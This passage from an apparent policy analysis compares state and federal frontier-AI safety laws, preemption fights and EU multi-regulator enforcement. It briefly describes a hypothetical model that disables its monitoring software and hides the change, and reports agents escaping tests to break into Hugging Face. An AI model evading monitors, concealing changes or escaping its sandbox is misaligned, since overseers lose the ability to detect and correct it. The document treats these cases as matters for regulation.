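| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

According to DLA Piper (2026), Illinois legislators chose between the two earlier laws where they differed. They followed New York on deadlines and penalties. The audit requirement was new, and *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls it a significant step beyond the earlier laws. It requires a developer above the revenue threshold to hire an independent firm with no financial interest in the developer, according to a summary by the technology vendor Carahsoft.

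Akerman points out that California and New York have no clear way to verify that a company is following its own framework. An audit helps, but it measures a company against its own promises. A developer with a vague framework might pass more easily than one with an ambitious one, which could tempt developers to promise less.

California and Illinois both provide for a future federal standard. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least as strict as the state's, and a developer can then satisfy California by following the federal rule. A developer that breaks the federal rule would also break California law, so the state could act even if federal officials didn't. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the Illinois clause also covers risk mitigation and audits, and it requires the state's emergency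 agency to list the federal rules that qualify. These clauses avoid some duplication without preemption, but they have little effect until there are federal rules to designate.

### One incident reported to three states

Imagine that at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027, after all three reporting duties have begun, a large developer discovers that one of its models has disabled the software that monitors it and hidden the change. The model was doing ordinary coding work inside the company. The company concludes that the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, which makes it a critical safety incident.

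The company must inform New York's office and both Illinois recipients by 9 a.m. on Thursday 4 March, and California's Office of Emergency Services by 16 March. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, California and Illinois instead require a report to a suitable public authority within 24 hours, by 9 a.m. on Tuesday. If the company has no earlier violations and misses the ordinary deadline in all three states, it could owe up to $3 million.

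The states' demands duplicate each other but don't conflict, so the company can write one careful report by Thursday and send it to everyone. The main drawback is that the people who understand the incident have to explain it while they are still containing it, and answer follow-up questions from three governments. The benefit is that all three governments learn of the incident, and one may act if the others overlook the report.

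But all three might miss an incident if their laws define incidents too narrowly. SB 53 counts a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, and deception only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it. So California may have had no right to a report when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face. Representative Erin Houchin, a Republican sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, cited an escape that month from a developer's test environment as the kind of incident companies shouldn't keep private (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

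### What the executive order has changed

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. It directed the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility" would be to challenge state AI laws, Broadband Breakfast reports. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for non-deployment funds from BEAD, a federal programme to extend broadband. These funds are for purposes other than building networks.

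The task force could change the law only by winning in court, and in late November 2026 Broadband Breakfast was still asking whether its work would lead to a ruling. A ruling had been most likely in Colorado, which passed an AI Act in 2024 against discrimination by automated systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over the act.

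Colorado's legislature replaced the Act before any court ruled. On 14 May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a new version that relies mainly on notifying people when companies use AI. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, said the new law dropped many important safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits may have hastened the change, but they can't fully explain it, because the legislature had already postponed the old Act and Polis had asked Congress to preempt laws like it, as Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, noted in testimony to Congress.

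As a result, no judge decided whether the 2024 Act was valid. A ruling would also have had limited relevance to the frontier laws, because Colorado's Act regulated how companies use AI to make decisions about people, whereas SB 53 mainly requires developers to disclose what they are doing about catastrophic risks.

States could challenge the funding condition under *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), in which the Supreme Court said that conditions on federal grants must be clear and related to the purpose of the spending. Congress created BEAD to extend broadband, so a state could argue that its AI laws have nothing to do with that purpose and that the President can't add the condition himself. The administration could answer that AI services depend on broadband and that the statute gives it discretion over the money. The threat of losing funds did not stop New York or Illinois from passing frontier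 AI laws. It may have discouraged poorer states, but there is little evidence of why legislators didn't introduce a bill.

On 1 July 2026 the FTC voted 2 to 0 to invite comments on a proposed policy statement, which says federal law impliedly preempts a law like Colorado's "to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". A state law gives way to a federal one when they conflict. The dispute is over whether the FTC's general power over unfair and deceptive practices amounts to a scheme that state AI laws conflict with. EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law.

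The executive order had asked the FTC to address state laws that make AI models alter truthful answers, on the theory that altered answers deceive customers. That theory hardly applies to a duty to report a safety incident. A policy statement also doesn't bind judges, who since *Loper Bright* decide for themselves what a federal statute means. The proposal could still make legislators hesitate to pass a law that the federal government says it will contest.

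Informal pressure had a more visible effect in Utah. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, proposed a bill that would have made frontier developers publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it unfixable. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate. The timing suggests the letter mattered. Fiefia then beat a sitting state senator in the Republican primary with 69.5% of the vote, so supporting AI regulation did not turn most of his party's primary voters against him.

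### States as a check on the President

In *Federalism as a Safeguard of the Separation of Powers* (2012), the law professor Jessica Bulman-Pozen argues that states can check the federal executive when Congress doesn't. Congress has given federal agencies broad powers and rarely supervises them closely, especially when the President's party controls Congress. But many federal statutes also give states a role in carrying them out. States have the means to resist the executive because they have their own staff and elected leaders, and some of those leaders also have a motive because they belong to the opposing party.

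On her account, a state that shares responsibility for a federal law can not only defend its own territory but also accuse the federal agency of ignoring what Congress wanted and offer a rival way to carry out the statute. The dispute then draws in Congress or the courts, which have to consider what the statute requires. This can work even when states act out of self-interest. A governor who wants to embarrass the President may still expose a real departure from the law.

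In a well-known example under the Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) refused in 2003 to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. Massachusetts and other states sued, and in 2007 the Supreme Court ruled 5 to 4 that the agency had the power to regulate these gases and had to justify its refusal under the statute. The Court gave states special consideration in deciding who could sue. It also treated a refusal to make a rule differently from a refusal to enforce one, which courts usually won't review.

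For frontier AI, this check is still incomplete because no federal safety statute gives states a role. California enforces SB 53 under its own authority. It can collect incident reports and sue a company even if federal agencies do nothing, so it can make up for some federal laxity. But a state, like a foreign regulator, can't lift a federal order such as the one on Fable 5.

The FRONTIER Act could create the shared role that Bulman-Pozen describes, even if it stopped states from writing their own rules. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, state attorneys general could opt in to receive incident and audit reports. They could also sue developers that break the federal rules, seeking penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. States could then enforce the law even if the federal regulator was lax, but they would have no way to respond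 to a danger that the federal rules left out.

Party politics may make states more willing to act. According to Lau and colleagues, Democrats will hold 30 governorships after the November 2026 elections and won attorney general's offices in five more states, including Texas and Ohio. These officials can resist a Republican president with less political risk than Utah's Republican senators could, and Republican states would have the same advantage under a Democratic president.

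### The case for one national rule

The strongest objection to state regulation is that a large state can in effect regulate the whole country. A developer is unlikely to train one model for California and another for Texas, and once it publishes a safety framework, everyone can read it. If California demands a costly change to how a company trains its models, customers in every state pay for it, even though only about one American in nine lives in California and can vote for its legislature.

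Even if California's rules are good, voters in other states may prefer faster development or different protections, and they can't vote out the legislators who made the rules. A state may also lack the classified intelligence needed to judge a military or cyber threat. On this view, a state that resists the President may be defeating a policy that a national majority voted for, rather than checking an abuse.

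The second objection is that burdens can accumulate without improving safety. Suppose ten states each require an annual audit of the same framework. If the auditors examine the same documents with the same methods, the tenth audit will find little that the first nine missed, but the company will still have to pay for it and supply staff to answer questions. States could also define an incident or a frontier model differently, so the company would need lawyers to work out what each law requires before its engineers could begin to comply.

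Thierer argues that such differences are especially harmful for AI because digital products become cheaper and more useful as more people use them. He notes that courts can strike down a state law whose costs to interstate commerce substantially outweigh its local benefits, but he wants Congress to act without waiting for them. The courts may offer companies little help. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from pigs whose mothers were kept in cramped conditions, although nearly all the affected farms were in other states.

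The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, estimated that overriding state AI laws would leave the federal budget about $600 billion better off by 2035. About $561 billion of this is tax revenue that the group expects from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the estimate depends on the group's own assumptions about adoption and productivity.

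The same analysis counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. These cover all kinds of AI regulation, so the count is a poor measure of the burden on frontier developers. By late 2026 only three states had comprehensive frontier safety laws, which Davis Wright Tremaine describes as using the same core template. Matt Schruers, who heads the trade group, also warns that inconsistent rules burden small businesses most, according to Keith. That objection is stronger against laws on ordinary uses of AI than against these three, which reserve their heaviest duties for companies with over $500 million in revenue.

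The case for a national rule therefore rests more on the risk of future conflicts between state laws than on conflicts that exist in 2026. Illinois added its audit requirement within ten months of California's law, and the next state could add something incompatible. Even Fiefia, who defends states as "laboratories of democracy", would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government. But this argument supports replacing state rules with a federal one, not removing them without a replacement. The Senate rejected removal without replacement on 1 July 2025, when it voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

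### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act began as part of a broader proposal. On 4 June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which would have frozen state AI laws for three years (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, 2026). The freeze covered how companies build models but left states free to regulate how people use them (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

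Some of the draft's critics wanted federal regulation. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026) calls the draft both the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier safety and harmful on balance, because of its sweeping preemption. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, told the Washington Examiner that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling" (*The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*). A group of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned that technology companies would use the freeze to challenge state protections in court.

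Obernolte and Trahan then put the safety provisions into the separate FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July with narrower preemption. Section 9 would bar new state duties only on the three subjects the Act regulates. States would keep their general laws, their protections for minors, their rules for people who deploy or use AI, and control over what their own agencies buy. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had objected to the draft, now backs the bill, according to a statement from Trahan's office.

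The July version still leaves much for a court to interpret. The word "new" could mean that states may keep their existing laws but not add to them. The summary from Trahan's office suggests otherwise, since it lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as the clause's targets. A judge would start with the statute's text and might give a sponsor's summary little weight.

The bill could also leave a gap between state and federal rules. It gives a new federal regulator 180 days to write minimum requirements for safety frameworks, and agencies often miss such deadlines. If the ban on state duties took effect before those requirements were ready, a developer might not owe a meaningful framework to either level of government in the meantime. One supporter, quoted in a copy of a press release on Capitol Releases, wants state laws to remain until their federal replacements are ready.

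On 19 November Trahan released an outline that would make the federal standard a floor for state laws instead of a ceiling. The federal law would override only weaker state laws and leave more protective ones in force. The change would have little effect if the federal regulator did its job well, but if the regulator became lax, states could strengthen their own rules. It would also give up much of what the sponsors promised in July, when Trahan said the bill offered developers "a single, clear national standard", because companies could still face 50 different sets of state rules on top of the federal minimum.

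The floor remained a proposal in early December 2026. Trahan had not published the full text by 29 November, and Obernolte had not signed on to her changes. Politico reported that she might proceed without him, according to Lau and colleagues. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as copied in September, lists only the bill's introduction and referral to two committees. Unfinished bills lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so supporters would have to reintroduce it. A Democratic House may prefer the floor, but President Trump could veto it.

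### Who decides that a state rule is more protective

A federal floor works only if somebody can compare the state rule with the federal one. Deadlines and the number of developers covered are easy to compare, since a 72-hour deadline is clearly stricter than a 15-day one. But a stricter rule is not always more protective. If a state required developers to publish details of a security weakness that federal law let them withhold, both the public and attackers would learn more.

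A state law can also be stronger than the federal law in one respect and weaker in another. Illinois, for example, could require faster reports but impose smaller penalties. If a court compared the laws as a whole, it might discard the faster deadline because of the smaller penalties. If it compared them provision by provision, it could keep the state's deadline and let the federal penalties apply. Comparing them this way would preserve the strongest protections but could leave companies with a combination of duties that no legislature designed.

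Existing federal laws differ on who decides whether a state law is more protective than the federal one. Under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, which covers financial privacy, a federal agency decides. That could produce a single expert answer, but for AI it might let the Commerce Department, the likely home of the new regulator, remove a state rule that had exposed the department's own lax oversight. Federal medical privacy rules preserve conflicting state laws that are stricter, and judges often have to make the comparison. Judges are more independent of the executive branch than an agency is, but companies might wait years for an answer, and courts in different regions could disagree.

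Under the Clean Air Act, California first decides whether its standards for new cars, taken together, are at least as protective as the federal ones. The EPA must then grant a waiver unless it finds that decision arbitrary or finds another defect listed in the Act. Other states may copy California's standards but can't write their own, so there are at most two sets.

A state that depends on federal permission can lose it when the government changes, as California did even under this favourable test. The EPA withdrew one of California's waivers in 2019 under President Trump and restored it in 2022 under President Biden. In 2025 Congress passed resolutions revoking several newer waivers, and California challenged the resolutions in court.

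For frontier AI, Congress could reduce these disputes by specifying in the statute that a shorter deadline, a more frequent audit or wider coverage counts as more protective, and that courts should compare one provision at a time. The state rule could remain in force while a company challenged it, unless the company showed that it could not obey both the state and federal rules or that the state rule would create a danger. Alan Butler, who heads EPIC, suggests reducing disputes another way, by matching the strongest state protections in federal law and leaving the remaining direct conflicts to ordinary preemption. States would have less reason to add their own rules as the federal rule came closer to the strictest state's, but that one state would then have set more of the policy for the rest.

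## How European regulators settle disagreements over the same company

The EU has rules for how its authorities share the supervision of a company, while Congress has yet to decide how federal and state regulators would share the supervision of frontier AI. Some of the EU rules assign a company to a single regulator, and others require one regulator to consult another. In data protection, a board of national regulators can overrule the regulator in charge.

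### Who may act on a frontier developer

| Authority | What it covers | Highest fine, as a share of worldwide turnover |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission, through its AI Office | The AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models, and some systems built on them | 3% for breaches of the model duties |
| National market-surveillance authorities | Most other AI systems, such as a recruitment tool that another company builds on a model | 7% for banned practices, 3% for most other breaches |
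| National data-protection authorities | Personal data used to train or run a model | 4% |
| Competition authorities, national and the Commission | Abuse of market power, cartels and mergers | 10% |

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents from a model's developer and run its own evaluation if the documents are insufficient. It can then require the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model. A national authority that thinks a model is dangerous can ask the Commission to use these powers but can't use them itself.

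The Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 law that amended the AI Act, moved more oversight to the AI Office in Brussels. The office now has sole charge of most AI systems made by the same company as the underlying model, or by another company in its group. It also oversees AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines, as CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* describes. The AI Office therefore oversees ChatGPT, while a Spanish authority oversees a customer-service tool that a Spanish firm builds on the same model. National authorities still oversee some sensitive uses, such as policing and border control, even when one company makes both the model and the system.

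This division spares a developer up to 27 national opinions on one chatbot. But if the AI Office does nothing, no national authority can take over under the AI Act. Data-protection and competition authorities can still act on the same chatbot under their own laws.

So far the AI Office has mostly requested information. It sent its first formal requests, in two sets, on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set concerned security, outside evaluations and monitoring of models in use. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published a detailed summary of their training data.

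The AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic questions about that summer's agent break-ins after it found that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

Lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers those incidents, because the agents escaped during tests and the Act mainly concerns models on the market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official as saying that the Commission won't apply the rules to the testing itself, but that they apply once a model gets out and affects the EU market. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the Commission could instead treat the escapes as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the EU's courts rejected both arguments, the Commission would have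 no power over such tests under the Act.

### How data-protection authorities overrule the one in charge

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has a more developed procedure for disagreements. When a company handles personal data in several EU countries, the authority in the country where it has its main EU office becomes the lead regulator. For Meta, X and OpenAI, that is Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC).

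1. The lead regulator investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned.
2. The others have four weeks to object. They must give reasons and show that the draft poses significant risks to people's rights.
3. The lead regulator either revises its draft or refers the dispute to the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the heads of the national authorities.
4. Under Article 65 of the GDPR, the Board has one month to decide by a two-thirds majority, or two months if the case is complex. If it fails, a simple majority can decide within another two weeks.
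5. The lead regulator issues the final decision within a month and has to follow the Board's ruling.

This is close to the majority rule in the earlier calculation, and the Court of Justice can make an outvoted lead regulator comply.

In an early case, the DPC began investigating in late 2018 whether WhatsApp, which belongs to Meta, told people clearly enough how it used their data. The other authorities disagreed with the DPC's draft decision, and on 28 July 2021 the Board required the DPC to find more violations and raise the fine. The 2023 case concerned Facebook's transfers of Europeans' data to the United States, where intelligence agencies might access it.

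| Case | What the Irish regulator proposed | What it imposed after the Board's ruling |
|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp, 2021 | A fine of €30–50 million and six months to comply | A fine of €225 million, further violations and three months to comply |
| Meta's data transfers, 2023 | Suspend the transfers, with no fine | Suspend the transfers, pay €1.2 billion and stop unlawfully processing data already sent |

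The DPC had argued that a fine on top of the suspension would be disproportionate. The fine ended up mattering more, because the European Commission approved a new legal basis for data transfers to the United States in July 2023, before the suspension was due to begin, and Meta could continue its transfers.

In both cases the Board corrected what most of its members saw as leniency. It did so again in a case about Facebook's advertising, in which the Irish regulator proposed a fine of at most €36 million and the final fine was €210 million. These increases show that the other authorities could make a reluctant lead regulator act, whereas the FDIC could not make the Office of Thrift Supervision act over Washington Mutual. They don't prove that the Irish drafts were too lenient, since a majority can also be too severe.

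The procedure is much less suited to correcting draft decisions that are too harsh than ones that are too lenient. An authority that finds a draft too harsh has to explain how it would endanger people's rights over their data, which is harder than explaining how a lenient one would. The authority may also have little reason to defend a company based in another country. But the Board doesn't accept every demand for a harsher decision. In its first such dispute, in 2020, over a data breach at Twitter, it rejected several attempts to add violations.

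Ireland's regulator, the DPC, has also accused the Board of overreach. After the Board told it to open further investigations into Meta's services, the DPC sued, arguing that the Board had no power to direct its inquiries. The EU's General Court ruled for the Board in January 2025. The DPC was defending its own authority, as Madison would have expected, but here that motive led it to challenge a body it thought had gone too far.

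### Italy and ChatGPT

A non-EU company with no main office in the EU has no lead regulator, so any national authority can act on its own. OpenAI was in that position in March 2023. Press reports of a bug that exposed some ChatGPT users' data on 20 March led Italy's authority, the Garante, to open an inquiry, according to its *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024). On 30 March the Garante ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy.

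Access returned about four weeks later, after OpenAI had met several conditions. IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy* reported that OpenAI made its privacy policy easier to find and gave people in the EU a form to opt out of having their data used for training. These changes also benefited people in countries whose regulators had not acted. A mistaken block would also have done limited harm, because OpenAI could separate Italian users from the rest, whereas Anthropic could not separate out foreign users of Fable 5.

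OpenAI established its main EU office in Dublin in February 2024. That November, Italy's Garante fined the company €15 million and ordered it to run a public information campaign. The Garante reasoned that it could still punish violations from before the Dublin office opened, and it left continuing ones to Ireland. A Rome court suspended the decision in March 2025 and annulled it on 18 March 2026 (Tribunale Ordinario di Roma, 2026).

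The court ruled only on jurisdiction. *OpenAI's €15M ChatGPT fine, annulled in 2026* explains that Ireland had become the lead regulator before Italy finished its case. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* summarises an analysis by the scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga, who say the judge never examined whether OpenAI had broken the GDPR. Almost three years after the original order, there was still no ruling on that question. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) describes the Italian fine as the only final GDPR enforcement decision on generative AI in Europe.

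The court's approach prevents two authorities from reaching opposite conclusions about the same product. But it lets a company change which regulator handles a pending case by opening an office in another country, much as Countrywide changed regulators with a new charter. OpenAI had ordinary business reasons to open a European headquarters, so the move doesn't prove that it was avoiding Italy's regulator. A legislature could remove the incentive to move for this reason by letting the first authority finish any case about conduct that predates the move.

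Ireland has often secured promises from AI companies instead of fining them. In August 2024 its Data Protection Commission (DPC) asked the Irish High Court to stop X from training its chatbot, Grok, on users' public posts. The case ended within a month, when X made its earlier undertaking permanent (Data Protection Commission, 2024). *DPC statement on AI agents* (Data Protection Commission, 2026), published on 4 December, says several companies had planned to train models on private messages that their agents could read, but have now promised not to.

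These promises came within weeks, faster than any fine in the cases above, and they apply across the EU. But they give other regulators no draft decision to object to, and the DPC did not name the companies, so outsiders would struggle to find out if a promise was weak.

### Authorities with no common superior

The Data Protection Board can't settle a dispute between a privacy regulator and a competition authority, because it has no power over competition authorities. The Court of Justice has partly filled this gap with two rules.

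The duty to consult comes from *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023). In 2019 Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, prohibited Facebook from combining users' data from different sources without their consent. The authority considered the practice an abuse of market power, partly because the practice violated the GDPR. Meta objected that only data-protection authorities could decide whether it had broken the GDPR.

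The Court held that a competition authority may find a GDPR violation if it needs that finding to establish an abuse. But it must first check whether a data-protection authority or a court has already ruled on the same or similar conduct. If one has, the competition authority can't contradict that ruling on data protection, though it can draw its own conclusions under competition law. If it is unsure what the ruling covers, or if a data-protection authority is still investigating, it must consult that authority and may have to wait for its decision. It must also consult if it suspects a violation that nobody is investigating.

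The competition authority can go ahead if the other authority raises no objection or does not answer within a reasonable time. A lax regulator therefore can't block a case by not replying, as it might if its consent were required. It might still delay a case by opening its own investigation and working slowly, since the Court did not say how long a reasonable time is. The Court noted that the Bundeskartellamt had contacted the German and Irish privacy regulators, which had not objected. The German case ended in October 2024, when Meta withdrew its appeal.

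Suppose a competition authority suspected a dominant messaging company of training a model on private messages. The DPC has said publicly that such training violates the GDPR, but its statement is not a formal decision about any company. The competition authority would therefore have to consult the DPC before relying on that view.

The Court based this duty on the principle of sincere cooperation in the EU treaties. The same principle could support a duty for the AI Office and national authorities to consult each other, although the Court has not yet ruled on that. The principle does not bind the US Department of Commerce.

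The other rule, from *bpost* (2022), limits repeated punishment. Belgium's postal regulator fined the postal company bpost €2.3 million in 2011 over its discount system, and the competition authority fined it €37.4 million in 2012 over the same system. A Belgian court later annulled the first fine because it found no discrimination, and bpost argued that the second fine punished it for conduct it had already been cleared of.

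EU law forbids trying or punishing anyone twice for the same offence, and the Court held that whether the offence is the same depends on the facts, not on which law each authority applies. A second case is still possible if the two laws pursue different, complementary aims and clear rules let the company foresee that both could apply. The authorities must also coordinate, bring their cases close together in time, and keep the total penalty in proportion to the offence.

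The limit applies only to penalties severe enough to count as criminal, whatever national law calls them. It would not stop two authorities from ordering a developer to make incompatible changes to a model.

### The Grok investigations

In late 2025 and early 2026, users of X could ask Grok to undress people in photographs. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites an estimate that X published at least 23,000 sexualised images of children this way. Several authorities in the EU and Britain opened cases within weeks.

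| Authority | Main issue | First formal step on the images in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ofcom, Britain's media regulator | Whether X protected users from illegal content | Investigation opened on 12 January |
| European Commission | Whether X assessed and reduced Grok's risks under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms | Investigation opened on 26 January |
| Paris prosecutors | Possible crimes | Police search of X's offices in early February |
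| Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's privacy regulator | Use of personal data | Investigations announced in early February |
| Ireland's DPC | Use of personal data under the GDPR | Inquiry notified to X on 16 February |

Spain's government also told prosecutors to investigate X, according to The Independent's *Grok AI chatbot faces yet another investigation*. Italy's authority, the Garante, did not open a case against X like the one it had brought against OpenAI. It warned users of deepfake tools, including Grok and ChatGPT, according to its annual report (Garante, 2026).

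The clearest coordination came from bodies that already had a duty to work together. Europol, the EU's police agency, helped the French with the search. The DPC acts for privacy regulators across the EU, so there is one inquiry instead of 27, and the other regulators will be able to object to its draft. There is little public evidence that regulators enforcing different laws worked together. Ofcom and the Commission, for example, each examined how X had assessed the risk of illegal content, but they acted under separate laws and made separate demands for evidence.

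The authorities got X to make some changes before any of them reached a verdict. *Europe's privacy watchdog launches 'large-scale' probe into Elon Musk's X* (Ziady, 2026) reports that in January, under threat of bans and fines, X restricted Grok's ability to produce some explicit images. Ofcom's inquiry also found that some accounts could see pornography on X without an age check, which Ofcom says X then fixed. But CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content* notes that Reuters later found Grok still produced sexualised images of people who had not consented.

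Formal decisions have been slow. Ofcom had not issued even a provisional finding by 14 October, nine months after it began investigating. The Commission's case was still undecided in early December. By then a new EU ban on AI tools that make such images had taken effect, which led Vergnolle to ask whether Europe needed another rule or better enforcement of its existing ones.

Having many regulators did not prevent the harm. X had sent the Commission three annual reports on its platform's risks, but Vergnolle found that none assessed Grok. One rated the spread of child abuse material a "low risk item". The Commission could have questioned the omission before the scandal, since Grok was already built into X.

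The many cases still did not cover everything. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* reports that Ofcom can't investigate the separate Grok app over illegal images it generates, because Britain's Online Safety Act does not cover that kind of chatbot. A second regulator enforcing the same law couldn't have investigated either, but a privacy regulator could still examine how the app used people's photographs.

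If several authorities fine X, the *bpost* rule will be relevant inside the EU. The Digital Services Act allows fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover and the GDPR up to 4%, so in theory the combined fines could reach 10%. X could argue that both fines punish the same conduct. The Commission and the DPC could reply that failing to assess a risk is different from misusing someone's photograph. The rule would not cover British fines, because it does not bind British authorities.

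### Delay and the need for another judge

The Board accounts for only a small part of the time data-protection cases take. Ireland referred the WhatsApp dispute to it on 3 June 2021, and the Board ruled 55 days later. The investigation and the argument over the draft had already taken about two and a half years. From April 2027, a new EU regulation will set a 15-month deadline for most cross-border investigations, with up to 12 more months for complex ones. Even 15 months is long for AI, because a developer may have replaced the model by then.

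Litigation has taken even longer. WhatsApp asked the EU's General Court to annul the Board's ruling, but in December 2022 the court refused to hear the case. It reasoned that the Irish regulator's final decision directly affected the company and the Board's ruling did not. WhatsApp could challenge the Irish decision in an Irish court, which would then have to ask the Court of Justice whether the Board's ruling was valid.

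The Court of Justice overturned that refusal on 10 February 2026, more than four and a half years after the Board's ruling. The Court held in *WhatsApp Ireland v European Data Protection Board* (2026) that a company can challenge the Board's binding decision directly, and sent the case back to the General Court to decide the merits. WhatsApp had called the Board an "unelected authority", according to The Irish Times' *WhatsApp wins right to challenge €225m Irish privacy fine* (2026).

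The Board settled the conflict between regulators. Ireland's regulator imposed each fine although it had proposed a smaller one or none. But if the Board can turn a proposal for no fine into a fine of €1.2 billion, it can overreach too, so it needs a court above it. The Board is not the final arbiter, because the Court of Justice has the last word on whether its decisions are lawful. Court review gives companies a safeguard against an excessive decision, but it adds a second lawsuit and further delay.

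The AI Act has no equivalent of this procedure. National governments send representatives to a European Artificial Intelligence Board, but it only advises. OpenAI could challenge an overly strict decision by the AI Office directly in the EU's courts. If the AI Office were too lenient, national authorities could ask it to act but could not outvote it the way they outvoted Ireland's regulator over WhatsApp and Meta.

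## Proposed designs: one regulator, several, or private verifiers

The EU gave the AI Office sole charge of the most capable models but settles privacy disputes by a vote of national regulators. Scholars were comparing a single AI regulator with many before any government regulated frontier models. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) looked for lessons in the history of treaties on trade, the environment and weapons.

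Cihon and colleagues found two advantages in a single international body: it has more power, and it costs less to run and take part in. From 1987, the Montreal Protocol, a treaty that protects the ozone layer, encouraged industry to use hydrofluorocarbons, although these are potent greenhouse gases. No environmental body had the authority to resolve this conflict, which lasted for decades. The World Trade Organization has so much authority that negotiators of environmental treaties avoid trade measures for fear of breaching its rules. Cihon and colleagues count this as evidence of effective central power. It could also be a warning, because the negotiators gave up measures that might have been lawful.

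Central bodies are also slow to set up and hard to change. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on cutting tariffs by 26%. The talks that began in 1986 involved 125 parties and took 91 months to agree on a 38% cut. Once a central body exists, lobbyists need to influence only one institution, and its failure affects everything it covers. Several bodies would all have to fail at once to do the same damage. Strict rules can also keep powerful countries out. For example, negotiators weakened the Paris Agreement on climate change so that the United States could join without a Senate vote.

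Other considerations could favour either a central body or several separate ones. Countries that can choose between organisations may pick a weak one, but campaigners against landmines left a deadlocked forum and won a ban in a new one. Cihon and colleagues conclude that a well-designed central body might help, but that locking in a bad one could be worse than fragmentation. They recommend watching whether the existing bodies contradict each other, coordinate, and fill gaps.

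In 2020 most of those bodies could not enforce anything, so the paper is mainly about whether anyone would act at all. Since then Commerce has made a developer switch off its best models worldwide, and the European Commission has gained the power to restrict models in its own market. The paper is less useful for understanding a regulator that acts too forcefully.

### The case for a single regulator

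The debate has since moved to national governments. In September 2026 the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a wide-ranging AI bill and a single regulator. Britain's experience with Grok supports this proposal, since Ofcom could investigate X but not the images that the separate Grok app generated. A single regulator with a broad mandate could have investigated both.

The shortage of experts is perhaps the best reason to have only one regulator. Suppose a thorough evaluation of a frontier model takes 40 specialists and a government can recruit 60. One agency could do the evaluation, but three agencies with 20 specialists each could not, unless they lent each other staff. Cihon and colleagues noted in 2020 that fragmented organisations each had to pay for the same scarce experts.

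A single agency can also act faster, because it doesn't need anyone's consent. The FDIC had to give 60 days' notice before it could act against Washington Mutual, and a dangerous model could spread in far less time. Responsibility is also clearer. If a model that one agency cleared causes a disaster, the public knows whom to blame, and the agency's officials know this in advance. With two agencies, each can assume that the other is running the difficult test.

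These arguments strongly support requiring one body to test models and answer for the results, but they give less support to letting its decisions stand unreviewed. An agency can act alone on the first day and still need a judge or a second agency to agree a few weeks later.

A government could also centralise testing and leave decisions to several regulators. This would require fewer specialists, but a test that missed a danger would mislead every regulator. The remaining 20 specialists might be more useful as a small second team with different methods than as additions to the first team.

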